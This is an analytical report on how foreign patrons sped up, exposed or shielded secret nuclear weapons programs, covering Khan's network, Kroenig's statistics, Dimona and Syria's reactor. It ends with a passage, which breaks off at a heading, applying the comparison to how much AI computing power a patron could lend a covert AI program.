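Khan's sales count as state help only if Pakistan's government was behind them, and the government has denied authorizing them. Khan said at different times that he had authorization and that the network made transfers without his active participation, but neither he nor the government offered proof. The army chief Aslam Beg claimed that Pakistan wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies, which would make the sales deliberate policy.

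At a Carnegie event with Kroenig, David Albright, who wrote a book about Khan's network, took a middle position based on the available evidence and the findings of international inspectors. He thought the transfers to North Korea had some higher-level support, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. The missile trade supports him on North Korea. Pakistan got the plans it wanted for a new missile and tested its own version of the Nodong in 1998, and leaders who received those plans would very likely have asked what North Korea was getting in return.

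Better evidence is unlikely to appear soon. Pakistan refused to let outside investigators question Khan, and members of his network had begun shredding papers and deleting files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*. Albright's position, which would take Libya off Kroenig's list of recipients but keep North Korea on it, still seems the most reasonable.

This matters for the skeptics' case because their clearest example of failure, Libya, probably had no state patron. Libya's suppliers mostly wanted money, and they could profit by selling used parts to a customer who couldn't tell them from new ones. A government that arms an ally against a shared enemy usually wants the weapons to work. Of Khan's three customers, the one that most likely had state backing also did best. But it was also the most capable to begin with, so its success can't be credited to Pakistan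 alone.

### When help speeds a program

Foreign help has saved the most time when the patron supplied a complete plant. At Dimona and Lanzhou, the recipient got buildings and machines that engineers elsewhere had already made to work together. Libya got parts and had to make them work together itself. A complete plant also removes the temptation to keep changing designs, a habit that delayed both Pakistan and Iraq.

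Advisers on site supply the tacit knowledge that Montgomery says blueprints lack, as the Soviet specialists did at Lanzhou. A patron has an advantage over the black market because it can send people whose work it knows. A government that recruits foreigners on its own may not be able to tell experts from frauds. Hymans cites Argentina's president Juan Perón, who put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear program. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he realized his mistake only when the rest of the world ridiculed the claim.

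The recipient's technical ability seems to matter most to whether foreign help works. North Korea needed only about a dozen centrifuges and some plans because its engineers could work out the rest. Libya's engineers could not, however much the country bought from Khan.

It is less clear whether a patron can make up for a weak recipient by doing nearly everything itself. Syria might have provided a test, since North Korea apparently helped it build a reactor in secret. Israel bombed the construction site in 2007, before anyone could find out whether the Syrians could run the reactor.

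## Across all cases, do countries that get help build the bomb sooner?

Countries that get help probably do build the bomb sooner, but the evidence across countries is weak. In the main statistical study, countries that had received sensitive nuclear assistance were several times as likely as others to get the bomb in any given year. However, that result depends on three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan, and it can't be reliably converted into years saved. Among programs that succeeded, those with foreign help actually took longer on average than those without, probably because most of the countries that succeeded alone were more advanced to begin with.

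### Kroenig's model

Kroenig's data set has one entry per country per year from 1945 to 2000, for a total of 5,901 entries covering 156 countries. Each entry records whether the country had ever received sensitive assistance and whether it got the bomb that year. Kroenig counts a country as getting the bomb when it first explodes a device or, if it doesn't test right away, when it first assembles a deliverable weapon. Nine countries got the bomb in that period.

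He then ran a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The "hazard" is the chance that a country without the bomb gets it in a given year. Each time a country gets the bomb, the model compares it with the countries that could have done so at the same point but didn't. If the countries that got the bomb were unusually likely to have had help, the model estimates a large effect for help. It assumes that help multiplies every country's yearly chance by the same factor, whether that chance was high or low to begin with.

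The model's output is the natural logarithm of that factor. With controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade, Kroenig's coefficient for help was 2.093. Since exp(2.093) = 8.11, a country with help had 8.11 times the yearly risk of a similar country without it, which is the 711 percent increase he reports.

Most of the recipients tried to build a bomb, but most of the 156 countries never did, so some of the 711 percent increase may reflect wanting a bomb rather than getting help with one. To address this, Kroenig reran the model on only the 18 countries that had weapons programs, which left 398 entries. The coefficient fell to 1.478, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 4.38, or an increase of 338 percent. This is the better figure for a question about speed because every country in the comparison was trying to build a bomb.

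Kroenig also tried matching, which pairs each aided entry with the most similar unaided one. Before matching, 75 percent of the aided entries met his threshold for industrial capacity, compared with 23 percent of the unaided ones. Afterward the shares were 75 and 73 percent. The estimated effect grew to a factor of 12.8. He calls this an increase of more than 1,200 percent, though the published coefficient implies about 1,180 percent.

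| Comparison | Countries | Entries | Coefficient | Risk multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, no controls | 156 | 5,901 | 3.323 | 28 | 4.3–179 |
| All countries, with controls | 156 | 5,901 | 2.093 | 8.1 | 2.3–28 |
| Countries with weapons programs | 18 | 398 | 1.478 | 4.4 | 1.1–17 |
| Matched countries | 48 | 280 | 2.552 | 12.8 | 1.7–96 |

The ranges are the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 of Kroenig's standard errors, converted in the same way, and they are very wide. Among countries with programs, the data fit a negligible effect about as well as a seventeenfold increase.

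The matched result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kroenig matched countries on wealth, industry, rivalry, alliances, democracy and trade, but not on whether they had a weapons program. A matched pair could therefore consist of a country building a bomb and a similar country with no interest in one. The 18-country model was meant to solve this same problem.

Industry had a much larger effect than help in every version of the analysis that included both. A country passed Kroenig's industrial threshold if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Among countries with weapons programs, passing it multiplied the yearly risk of building the bomb by about 26.

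### From yearly risk to years

Converting a hazard ratio into a number of years requires an assumption about how likely a program is to succeed in each year without help. Kroenig's method leaves that likelihood unspecified by design.

Suppose, as the simplest assumption, that an unaided program has the same 3 percent chance of producing a bomb every year. Half of such programs would succeed within ln(0.5) / ln(0.97), or about 23 years. Multiplying the yearly chance by 4.38 raises it to about 13 percent and cuts this median wait to about 5 years. The 3 percent is invented but plausible, since the average would be a little over 2 percent a year if all nine successes fell within the 398 program-years.

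In this example help saves 18 years, far more than the estimates of about five years for Israel and two for Pakistan. One reason is that the 23-year wait includes programs that would have taken decades or never finished. Helping such programs finish shortens the median wait a lot, even if the same help would save a competent program only a year or two.

A constant yearly chance of success is also unrealistic. Nobody builds a bomb in the first year, and a program that has run for a decade has usually finished some of the hard parts. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily with the program's age, the same hazard ratio divides the median wait by the square root of 4.38. A 23-year wait then falls to 11 years, not to 5 as it would with a constant chance.

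The uncertainty in the ratio itself matters even more. With the constant 3 percent chance, the ratio's 95 percent range implies a median wait of between one and 20 years. Kroenig's study is evidence that help makes success more likely, but it provides very little information about how much sooner success comes.

### Three successes

Only three of the nine countries that got the bomb by 2000 had received sensitive assistance: China, Israel and Pakistan. When Kroenig removed any one of them from his analysis, his findings didn't change, but removing any two made the effect of help statistically insignificant. As he says, this is unsurprising, since only one aided success then remains. But it also means that a few unusual features of two countries could produce the whole result.

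The way patrons choose recipients could also produce this pattern. In other work, Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them. Such a country probably wants a bomb more than most, and might have tried harder and finished sooner even without help. Kroenig controls for whether a country had at least one long-running rivalry, but that puts Israel in the 1950s in the same category as countries with much milder disputes. Patrons may also prefer recipients that look capable of using the help, since a failed program does nothing to weaken the shared enemy.

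Weak programs have more reason to ask for help, which biases the estimate in the other direction. It is hard to say which bias is larger. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the controls for wealth and industry account for some of the weakness, but nothing in the model directly measures how badly a government wanted a bomb.

Most recipients never built a bomb. Nine of the twelve in Kroenig's data had none by 2000, and eight still have none. The ninth, North Korea, tested a device in 2006. Counting it as a fourth aided success would be misleading, because that device used plutonium and Pakistan's help was with enriching uranium.

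Some of Kroenig's debatable choices make help look less useful. He dates Pakistan's first help to 1974, when France agreed to supply a reprocessing plant that it never finished. His data therefore count Pakistan as an aided country without a bomb for years before the Chinese help that mattered arrived. The argument over whether A. Q. Khan acted for his government hardly affects the results, because Libya and North Korea enter the aided group only in 1997, and no country got its first bomb between then and 2000.

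Undiscovered help is a harder problem. Kroenig thinks he has missed little, because secret transfers usually become known within a few years. But Francis Perrin did not publicly confirm that France had helped with Israel's reprocessing plant until 1986, more than 20 years later. Historians also study successful programs more closely. If help to little-known programs that failed is more likely to stay hidden, the data will make help look more effective than it was.

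### How long the programs took

The simplest check on Kroenig's model is to compare the programs directly. Hymans's list of 17 serious weapons projects, which he took from an earlier version of Bleek's count, is a good place to start. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Hymans's book, name the countries. Sorting them by whether they appear among Kroenig's recipients gives this:

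| | Got the bomb | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive help | China, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya |
| No sensitive help | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, India, South Africa | South Korea, Syria, Yugoslavia |

Half of the aided projects succeeded, compared with two-thirds of the unaided ones. But the unaided group includes four of the leading industrial powers of the 1940s and 1950s. Without them, two of five unaided projects succeeded, a slightly lower rate than in the aided group. The numbers are so small that moving one country from one group to the other could reverse the comparison.

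Some countries counted as receiving "no sensitive help" still drew on knowledge from abroad. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs gave its secrets to Moscow, and Bertrand Goldschmidt brought wartime experience of plutonium chemistry back to France.

The dates of the ten successful programs show an even larger gap between the two groups.

| Program | First sensitive help | Start | First weapon | Years |
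|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 or 1959 | 1955 | 1966–1969 | 11–14 |
| Pakistan | 1974 from France, about 1981 from China | 1972 | 1984–1998 | 12–26 |
| North Korea | 1997 | About 1980 | 2006 | About 26 |
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | None | 1943 or 1945 | 1949 | 4–6 |
| Britain | None | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | None | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
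| India | None | 1964 | 1974 or 1988 | 10–24 |
| South Africa | None | 1974 | 1979 or 1982 | 5–8 |

The ranges reflect disputes over what counts as a start or a first weapon. Pakistan's range runs from Khan's 1984 claim to the 1998 test. North Korea's 1980 date is when it began building its plutonium reactor, according to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), but it may have decided to seek a bomb earlier or later. The American, Soviet, British and South African dates are conventional.

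On these dates, the aided programs took about 15 to 19 years on average and the unaided ones about 6 to 9. This doesn't show that help slows programs down, because a country that can build a bomb in five years has little need for foreign help. The United States and the Soviet Union could also spend far more than Israel or Pakistan could, and the United States was fighting a world war.

Hymans divides the same projects by date instead. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he calculates that the seven projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while the three later ones that succeeded took about 17. Both groups include countries that had help, with China and Israel in the early group and Pakistan and North Korea in the later one. The fastest program in each group had no sensitive help.

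The 17-year average deserves little weight because it combines programs as different as South Africa's and North Korea's and leaves out all the projects that failed. But the slowdown is real, and it happened as help became more common. Two of the seven early projects received sensitive assistance, compared with six of the ten later ones. If help were as powerful as Kroenig's larger estimates suggest, it should have offset more of the slowdown, whatever caused it.

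Hymans blames the slowdown on worse management. He rejects the idea that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause, because the slowdown began in the 1970s and the treaty's inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s. He also doesn't think a lack of money explains it. At the start of their projects, the countries that succeeded had an average income per person of $3,773 in 1990 dollars, while those that failed had $5,520. This seems to conflict with Kroenig's finding about industry, but income and industry are different measures. China in 1955 was very poor but had steelworks and engineers, while an oil exporter can be rich without either.

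The most informative comparison is between countries that resembled each other. China and India were both huge and poor when they started, and a nuclear test can mark the end point for both. China took nine years with Soviet help, and India took ten without any sensitive assistance. That one-year difference is much smaller than the hazard ratios would suggest. But China lost Soviet help halfway through, and India had foreign help with its civil nuclear program.

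### Civil nuclear help

If civil help also speeds up weapons programs, some countries in the unaided group did have help, and Kroenig's comparison understates the effect of foreign help. Matthew Fuhrmann's study of civil nuclear agreements found that they made countries more likely to seek and get the bomb, and he thinks the effect is strongest when a country feels threatened. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller's summary of this research, they linked proliferation to technical aid with the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology.

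Miller found no clear link between pursuing nuclear weapons and having a nuclear energy program, which he defined as having a power reactor in operation or under construction. Twenty-eight countries had such a program between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing a weapon. The energy program came before the weapons program in only five countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons program started, and scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb at all.

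Miller's figures give only weak support to the fear that nuclear energy programs lead to weapons programs. From 1954 to 2000, the chance of starting a weapons program was 0.51 percent a year in countries with an energy program and 0.20 percent in others, but the higher rate reflects just four starts in 780 country-years. When Miller counted only reactors already in operation, the order reversed, with 0.17 percent a year for countries that had one and 0.25 percent for those that didn't. After he controlled for wealth and industry, an energy program was associated with 40 percent higher odds of starting, which was not statistically significant, while industrial capacity was associated with odds seven times as high.

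He also compared success rates, which bear more directly on whether civil help speeds a bomb program. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy program succeeded, as did three of the eight that pursued them without one. A consortium led by the United States briefly had a power reactor under construction in North Korea in the early 2000s, and counting that alone as an energy program would change the success rates to 50 percent with a program and about 29 percent without. Other scholars' lists of weapons programs give little support for an advantage either way.

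Miller argues that nuclear energy programs make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. They attract attention from intelligence agencies and depend on foreign suppliers, who can cut them off. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only 12 made the fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government could lose the supplies it needs to keep its power stations running if other countries discover that it has a weapons program.

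Miller's findings may be compatible with Fuhrmann's. Fuhrmann counted all kinds of civil cooperation, including training and research reactors. More than 20 countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Training can spread useful skills without creating an electricity industry that sanctions could damage. The civil help most useful to a bomb program may therefore be the kind that Miller's study leaves out.

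Another argument is that civil help keeps countries away from the bomb by giving suppliers something to bargain with. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements (Gibbons 2019, *Supply to Deny*). Gibbons's case studies suggest that this offer persuaded some states to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kroenig had guessed at something similar because, in his models, countries that received help building reactors were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb.

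Hymans goes further and argues that civil help can slow a badly run weapons program by giving its scientists a way to leave. His example is Yugoslavia, which sent many young scientists to Western laboratories from the early 1950s. Thousands of its scientists and engineers eventually emigrated, including several whom Tito's original nuclear plans depended on. The physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons.

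In his review for the McAllister and colleagues roundtable, Fuhrmann accepts that Hymans may be right that civil help held back Yugoslavia's weapons program, but he struggles to think of another country where this happened. He counts ten badly governed or partly badly governed states that pursued nuclear weapons, and says that one of them, India, clearly benefited from civil help. He also thinks that Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better with more foreign training. Libya was so short of skilled people that more training seems more likely to have helped its program than to have held it back.

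Studies of civil nuclear help mostly examine whether countries start a weapons program or ever finish one, not how many years they take. Their findings suggest that training and research cooperation can shorten the early stages, when a country is still producing its first generation of nuclear scientists. There is little sign that owning a power reactor shortens the later stages.

### Doubts about the statistics

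Kroenig tested his result more thoroughly than most. He tried other dates for when countries got the bomb, left out his control variables one at a time, and added sensitive assistance to two earlier teams' models. Sensitive assistance still had a positive and statistically significant effect each time. These tests address part of Montgomery and Sagan's complaint that researchers rarely try alternative dates, but not their second complaint, that researchers overlook influences like prestige and bureaucratic power and often use poor stand-ins for what they claim to measure.

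How much a country trades is a poor stand-in for its leaders' commitment to growth through trade. Kroenig found that openness to trade, measured as imports plus exports divided by the size of the economy, made no difference to a country's chance of getting the bomb. But Solingen and Malnight (2023) note in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that South Korea's president Park Chung-hee committed the country to growth through foreign trade in 1964, when it still traded very little. Kroenig's measure would miss this kind of political change, which they think makes leaders reluctant to pursue a bomb.

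Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) is the closest thing to a later re-test. It examined 31 variables from the statistical literature together. As Solingen and Malnight describe it, Bell reran models with many different combinations of variables to see which results held up. He also fitted models to part of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. Finally, he used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data, to look for patterns that ordinary models miss. No variable consistently explained or predicted which countries sought or got the bomb, and the elaborate models predicted little better than a very simple one.

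Bell's findings should lower confidence in any single estimate from this literature, including Kroenig's, but they don't show that help is useless. Bell stresses that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable has no effect, especially with so few successes to study. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the same problem in research on the treaty, where the small number of successful programs limits what any test can detect.

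More data would not solve every problem, because the world has changed since the first cases. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) objects that most studies treat the causes of proliferation as the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get and states have created a system of treaties and inspections. Kroenig likewise applies a single multiplier to Soviet help to China in 1958 and Pakistani help to Libya in 1997.

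Kroenig also treats help and a country's own abilities as separate influences, so the multiplier is the same for every recipient. But the histories of Libya and North Korea suggest that the value of help depends on who receives it. Solingen and Malnight argue that models without such interactions produce average effects that are close to useless. An average of Israel and Libya, for example, describes neither country. A comparison with one or two similar countries is likely to be a better guide to a new program than the 338 percent figure.

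## Did a foreign patron make a secret program easier or harder to hide?

A foreign patron usually made a secret program harder to hide. Foreign engineers, shipments and officials gave outsiders more to notice, and provided many of the clues that pointed to Israel's reactor and later to Syria's. But discovery often changed little. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs years after the United States learned of their programs.

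A patron can also protect a program. If French help brought Israel's first bomb forward by about five years, others had about five fewer years to find the project and stop it. The patron's officials can lie for the recipient, and a powerful patron can block sanctions or discourage an attack.

### How Washington found Dimona

France and Israel signed the Dimona agreement in the autumn of 1957. The earliest known American document to mention the reactor dates from August 2, 1960. Cohen and Burr trace the clues that American officials missed in between, several of which came from the supplier countries.

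In March 1958 the State Department asked its embassy in Tel Aviv about a newspaper report in which a French minister said France was supplying Israel with uranium. Bergmann, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, told an American diplomat that the minister "did not know what he was talking about." Bergmann then mentioned plans for an "experimental nuclear reactor," which American analysts took to be the small American reactor at Soreq.

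Norway came closer to exposing the project. In June 1959 its foreign ministry told a visiting American official that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water. The American embassy in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to Washington, where senior officials didn't see it until December 1960. Some British officials had wanted to tell the Americans about the sale, but their government kept quiet.

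The French staff were easy to notice. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor Is Kept No Secret* described a French colony in Beersheba and said that most of the French scientists and engineers drove cars with French number plates. The article presented this as proof that Israel had hidden nothing, a claim that helped a government accused of deceiving its closest friend. But the detail is believable, because the first American report also began with gossip about French workers. In July 1960 an employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor told embassy officials that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard it from an Israeli oil executive.

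France then helped with the cover-up. When an American official in Paris asked about the project that November, a member of the CEA denied that it was helping Israel build a power reactor. The denial was literally true, since Dimona was not designed to produce electricity. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls the answer a deliberate attempt to mislead. Cohen and Burr are more cautious, because so few people at the CEA knew about the deal that the CEA member may have believed what he said.

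The most persuasive witness was Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer advising the Israelis on training. He noticed that they were preparing far more people than their declared projects needed. Someone at one institute let slip that the staff expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg reported this to American officials in Paris and Washington within days of leaving Israel.

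By then American analysts had photographs of the site, which they interpreted by comparing it with French reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site Near Beersheba* (1960) cited "extensive evidence" of French plans, equipment and training. It listed four kinds of reactor that Israel might be building, each with a French counterpart. The analysts thought the most likely was a 100-megawatt model, about four times Dimona's rated power. They also took the secrecy as a sign that Israel wanted plutonium for weapons.

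An official review in January 1961 concluded that the agencies had held useful clues since April 1958. In mid-1959, for example, analysts received a report about the Negev site but discounted it because other parts of the report were plainly false. Better analysis might therefore have exposed Dimona one or two years sooner. Dino Brugioni, who interpreted photographs for the CIA, later said that President Eisenhower had seen aerial pictures of the excavation in 1958 and hadn't reacted. The review doesn't mention those pictures, and his story remains unconfirmed.

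Other intelligence services did no better. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that in 1985 West German intelligence was still looking for proof that Israel had nuclear weapons. East Germany's best sources on the subject were inside the West German government.

### The plutonium plant

In an early report on Dimona, dated December 2, 1960, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together nuclear analysts from several American agencies, correctly stated that the Israeli project included a "plutonium separation plant," or reprocessing plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, published the document and call it the only known American intelligence report to state this unequivocally. In later estimates, for most of the 1960s, analysts treated reprocessing as something Israel had yet to decide on.

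Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call the change a mystery and suggest that only a few officials may have known what the committee knew. It seems more likely that the committee had inferred the plant's existence without direct evidence. Its report gave no reasons. At a White House meeting on December 19, Eisenhower's science adviser questioned whether there was a separation plant. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that his people believed there was, and that it would make no sense for the Israelis to do only part of the job. That is a good argument, but analysts tend to drop such arguments once they hear a plausible alternative.

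France and Israel soon supplied one by telling Washington that Dimona's plutonium would go back to France, in which case Israel wouldn't need its own reprocessing plant. Censors have still not released the material on reprocessing in the main intelligence estimate of December 8, so firmer evidence may yet turn up.

The plant was also easier to hide because, according to Jewish Virtual Library, Saint-Gobain's contract was not part of the official agreement between the governments. French officials could therefore admit to the reactor without mentioning the plant, which very few people in either country knew about. France's involvement helped to expose the reactor but not the plant, which mattered most for a bomb.

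American inspections made Israel's deception worse. Teams visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, and the staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. In 1966 the inspectors conceded a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since their last visit. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that a plant for separating plutonium was finished or nearly finished, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. State Department analysts found parts of the story plausible and urged the next team to check it. That team visited in April, about a month before Israel assembled its first devices, and reported that Dimona had no such plant, finished or under construction.

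### Khan's network and the BBC China

A. Q. Khan's business was easier to penetrate than a government-to-government deal because it relied on private companies in many countries. Western governments were already tracking Pakistan's purchases in the late 1970s. In 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges from a company in Pennsylvania. But the weapons-grade uranium that China reportedly gave Pakistan traveled on a Pakistani military plane, so no customs officer or shipping clerk could see it.

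Khan's sales to other countries had the same weakness as his purchases. George Tenet, then CIA director, said in February 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer at a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts for Libya, later said he had passed information to the CIA.

In October 2003 American and British officials arranged for a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, to stop at the Italian port of Taranto, where searchers found some of these centrifuge parts on their way from Dubai to Libya. The seizure made further denials pointless, and in December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons program. Libya had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure may only have hurried a decision that Muammar Gaddafi was already considering.

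Once the agencies had penetrated the network, they could identify more suppliers and customers the longer they watched, but Khan went on selling in the meantime. His best-documented losses are weak evidence about the risks of a state patron, because Libya probably didn't have one. A commercial supplier needs factories, middlemen and freight companies, and any of their employees may talk.

### Syria's hidden reactor

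North Korea's help to Syria stayed secret longer than France's help to Israel. Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert near the Euphrates. The builders disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof, and left out the fences and air defenses that might have drawn attention. American analysts noticed the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was for.

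They found out in spring 2007, when Israel shared photographs taken inside. These showed a reactor of the same type as North Korea's at Yongbyon, which American analysts had studied for two decades. The United States later released a picture of a senior North Korean nuclear official in Syria with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. As at Dimona, the supplier's known designs and visiting staff helped outsiders identify the site.

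Al-Kibar had been under construction for about six years by then, compared with about two for Dimona when the Americans heard of it. North Korea's isolation is a likely reason for the longer secrecy, since it had no free press, no talkative ministers and few engineers who could travel freely. In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang describes Syria's attempt as nearly successful, and he doubts that many other states would dare to hide a reactor above ground.

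The American and Israeli governments had the same photographs but reacted differently. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no reprocessing plant. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor. Israel destroyed it on September 6, 2007, before it had started up, and North Korea, which had been able to supply the reactor, had no means of defending it from 4,000 miles away.

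### Supplying a program and protecting it

The supplier and the protector of a weapons program can be different countries. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) identifies four ways to pursue the bomb: hedging (preparing the option without using it), sprinting openly, hiding, and sheltered pursuit, in which a major power tolerates the program and shields it from sanctions or attack. The protector may dislike the program and give it no technical help. It usually wants something else from the state building the bomb, and the state has to finish before that need passes.

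Pakistan is the clearest case. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid because of Pakistan's enrichment work. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance. *Not at Any Price* (2021) reports that President Carter and General Zia agreed by telephone to send American support through Pakistan's military intelligence service. Aid to Pakistan itself soon resumed on a much larger scale. Meanwhile, China was providing the bomb design and, reportedly, weapons-grade uranium.

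Congress tried to set a limit in 1985 with the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989, though Pakistan probably had a usable weapon from about 1985. Bush refused in October 1990, 20 months after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The protection therefore lasted about as long as the war, and probably long enough for Pakistan to get a weapon. A South Asian Voices review of a book on the amendment supports the author's view that each country used the other and that Pakistan did so "more adeptly."

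In *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Fair uses American documents to argue that India, too, was well aware of Pakistan's progress throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Her suggestion that Pakistan was a covert nuclear power perhaps as early as 1979 is harder to accept, because Pakistan had barely begun enriching uranium by then.

China protected North Korea without helping it build a bomb. It had refused North Korean requests for help with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. But when the United States sought United Nations sanctions in 1993 and 1994, China signaled that it would not support them. Narang argues that China preferred a nuclear North Korea to a collapsed one. North Korea could also shell Seoul if the United States attacked, so it is hard to say how much China's protection added against a military strike, though it clearly weakened the economic pressure.

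Israel fits Narang's category less well. He counts the United States as Israel's protector, but Israel worked hard to deceive the Americans, and President Kennedy pressed hard for inspections. The strongest evidence that the United States sheltered the program is the secret understanding that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached in 1969, two years after Israel assembled its first devices. Until then, Israel was mostly hiding the program from a US government that didn't want a confrontation.

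| Program | Main outside supplier | Protector | Discovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | France | United States, clearly only from 1969 | 1960 | First devices in 1967 |
| Pakistan | China | United States, 1980–1990 | By 1979 | Usable weapon in about 1985 |
| North Korea | Little help with plutonium; Pakistan for centrifuges | China | Late 1980s | First test in 2006 |
| Syria | North Korea | None | 2007 | Reactor bombed in 2007 |
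| Libya | Khan's network | None | By 2003 | Program given up in 2003 |

Narang found that South Africa was the only one of ten states to succeed in building a bomb in hiding, while all three states sheltered by a patron succeeded (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). If Israel were counted as hiding instead, two of eleven hiding states would have succeeded, along with both remaining sheltered states. That still favors shelter, but with only two sheltered cases. Switzer (2024), reviewing Narang's book, objects that the theory is a rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model. Shelter is also easier to recognize after a program has succeeded. For example, the Soviet Union might have sheltered China in the late 1950s, but the relationship broke down before anyone could tell.

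### What detection changed

Early discovery could have mattered a great deal in Israel's case. *Dimona Revealed* suggests that the late 1950s may have been the only time when the United States could have persuaded Israel to give up the project in exchange for a security guarantee. Having a patron also makes a program more vulnerable, because opponents can pressure the supplier, as the United States did when it got France to cancel Pakistan's reprocessing plant.

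By December 1960 Eisenhower had only weeks left in office. His officials complained privately that Israel had duped them, but in public the State Department welcomed Israel's assurance that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. Kennedy used the discovery to get inspections, but he did not get Israel to stop the work.

China's program shows another reason discovery can come too late. By 1963 the Kennedy administration knew that China was close to a bomb and proposed joint pressure, possibly including military action, to the Soviet Union, China's former patron, but Moscow wasn't interested. An American study in April 1964 found that an attack would put China's plants out of operation for four or five years at best, and that China might have other plants nobody had found. American intelligence had also been slow to notice the end of Soviet help, and still hadn't realized it in December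 1960, four months after the last Soviet advisers left.

Secrecy gave all these programs time, but it mattered less than what other governments were willing to do once they knew. Israel bombed al-Kibar within months of getting the photographs, although the Americans doubted that it was part of a weapons program. The United States had much better evidence of Pakistan's weapons program but kept sending aid for a decade.

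## How much computing power could a patron lend a covert AI program?

A patron with a very large stock of AI chips could lend a covert program several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. If a program that already had 500,000 got another 300,000, it might finish ten years of work in about seven. That estimate extends a rough rule from a 2026 scenario, because no one has data from a real covert AI program. Today only the United States could lend that much compute with little effect on its own supply.

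### How chips resemble fissile material

AI chips, like fissile material, are scarce largely because few plants can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all of the leading chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch their finest features. Nvidia's top chip cost $34,000 in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Someone also has to ship and house them and supply each one with about 1,000 watts, so inspectors can count them and customs officers can stop them at a border.

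A government that loses access to this supply chain can't quickly replace it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

But chips lose their value much faster than fissile material does. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The median time from a leading AI chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. A government that stored chips for years, as Pakistan reportedly did with Chinese uranium, would be left with outdated ones.

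A developer can also use chips that are in another country, whereas a nuclear weapons program needs physical possession of the uranium for its bombs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls each year as researchers find better algorithms, while a given bomb design always needs the same amount of uranium. If the requirement halved every year, then three years from now a program with 500,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes 4 million today. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* warns that university-scale hardware might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If that happens, a covert program would have little need for a patron's chips.

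### Who has chips to lend

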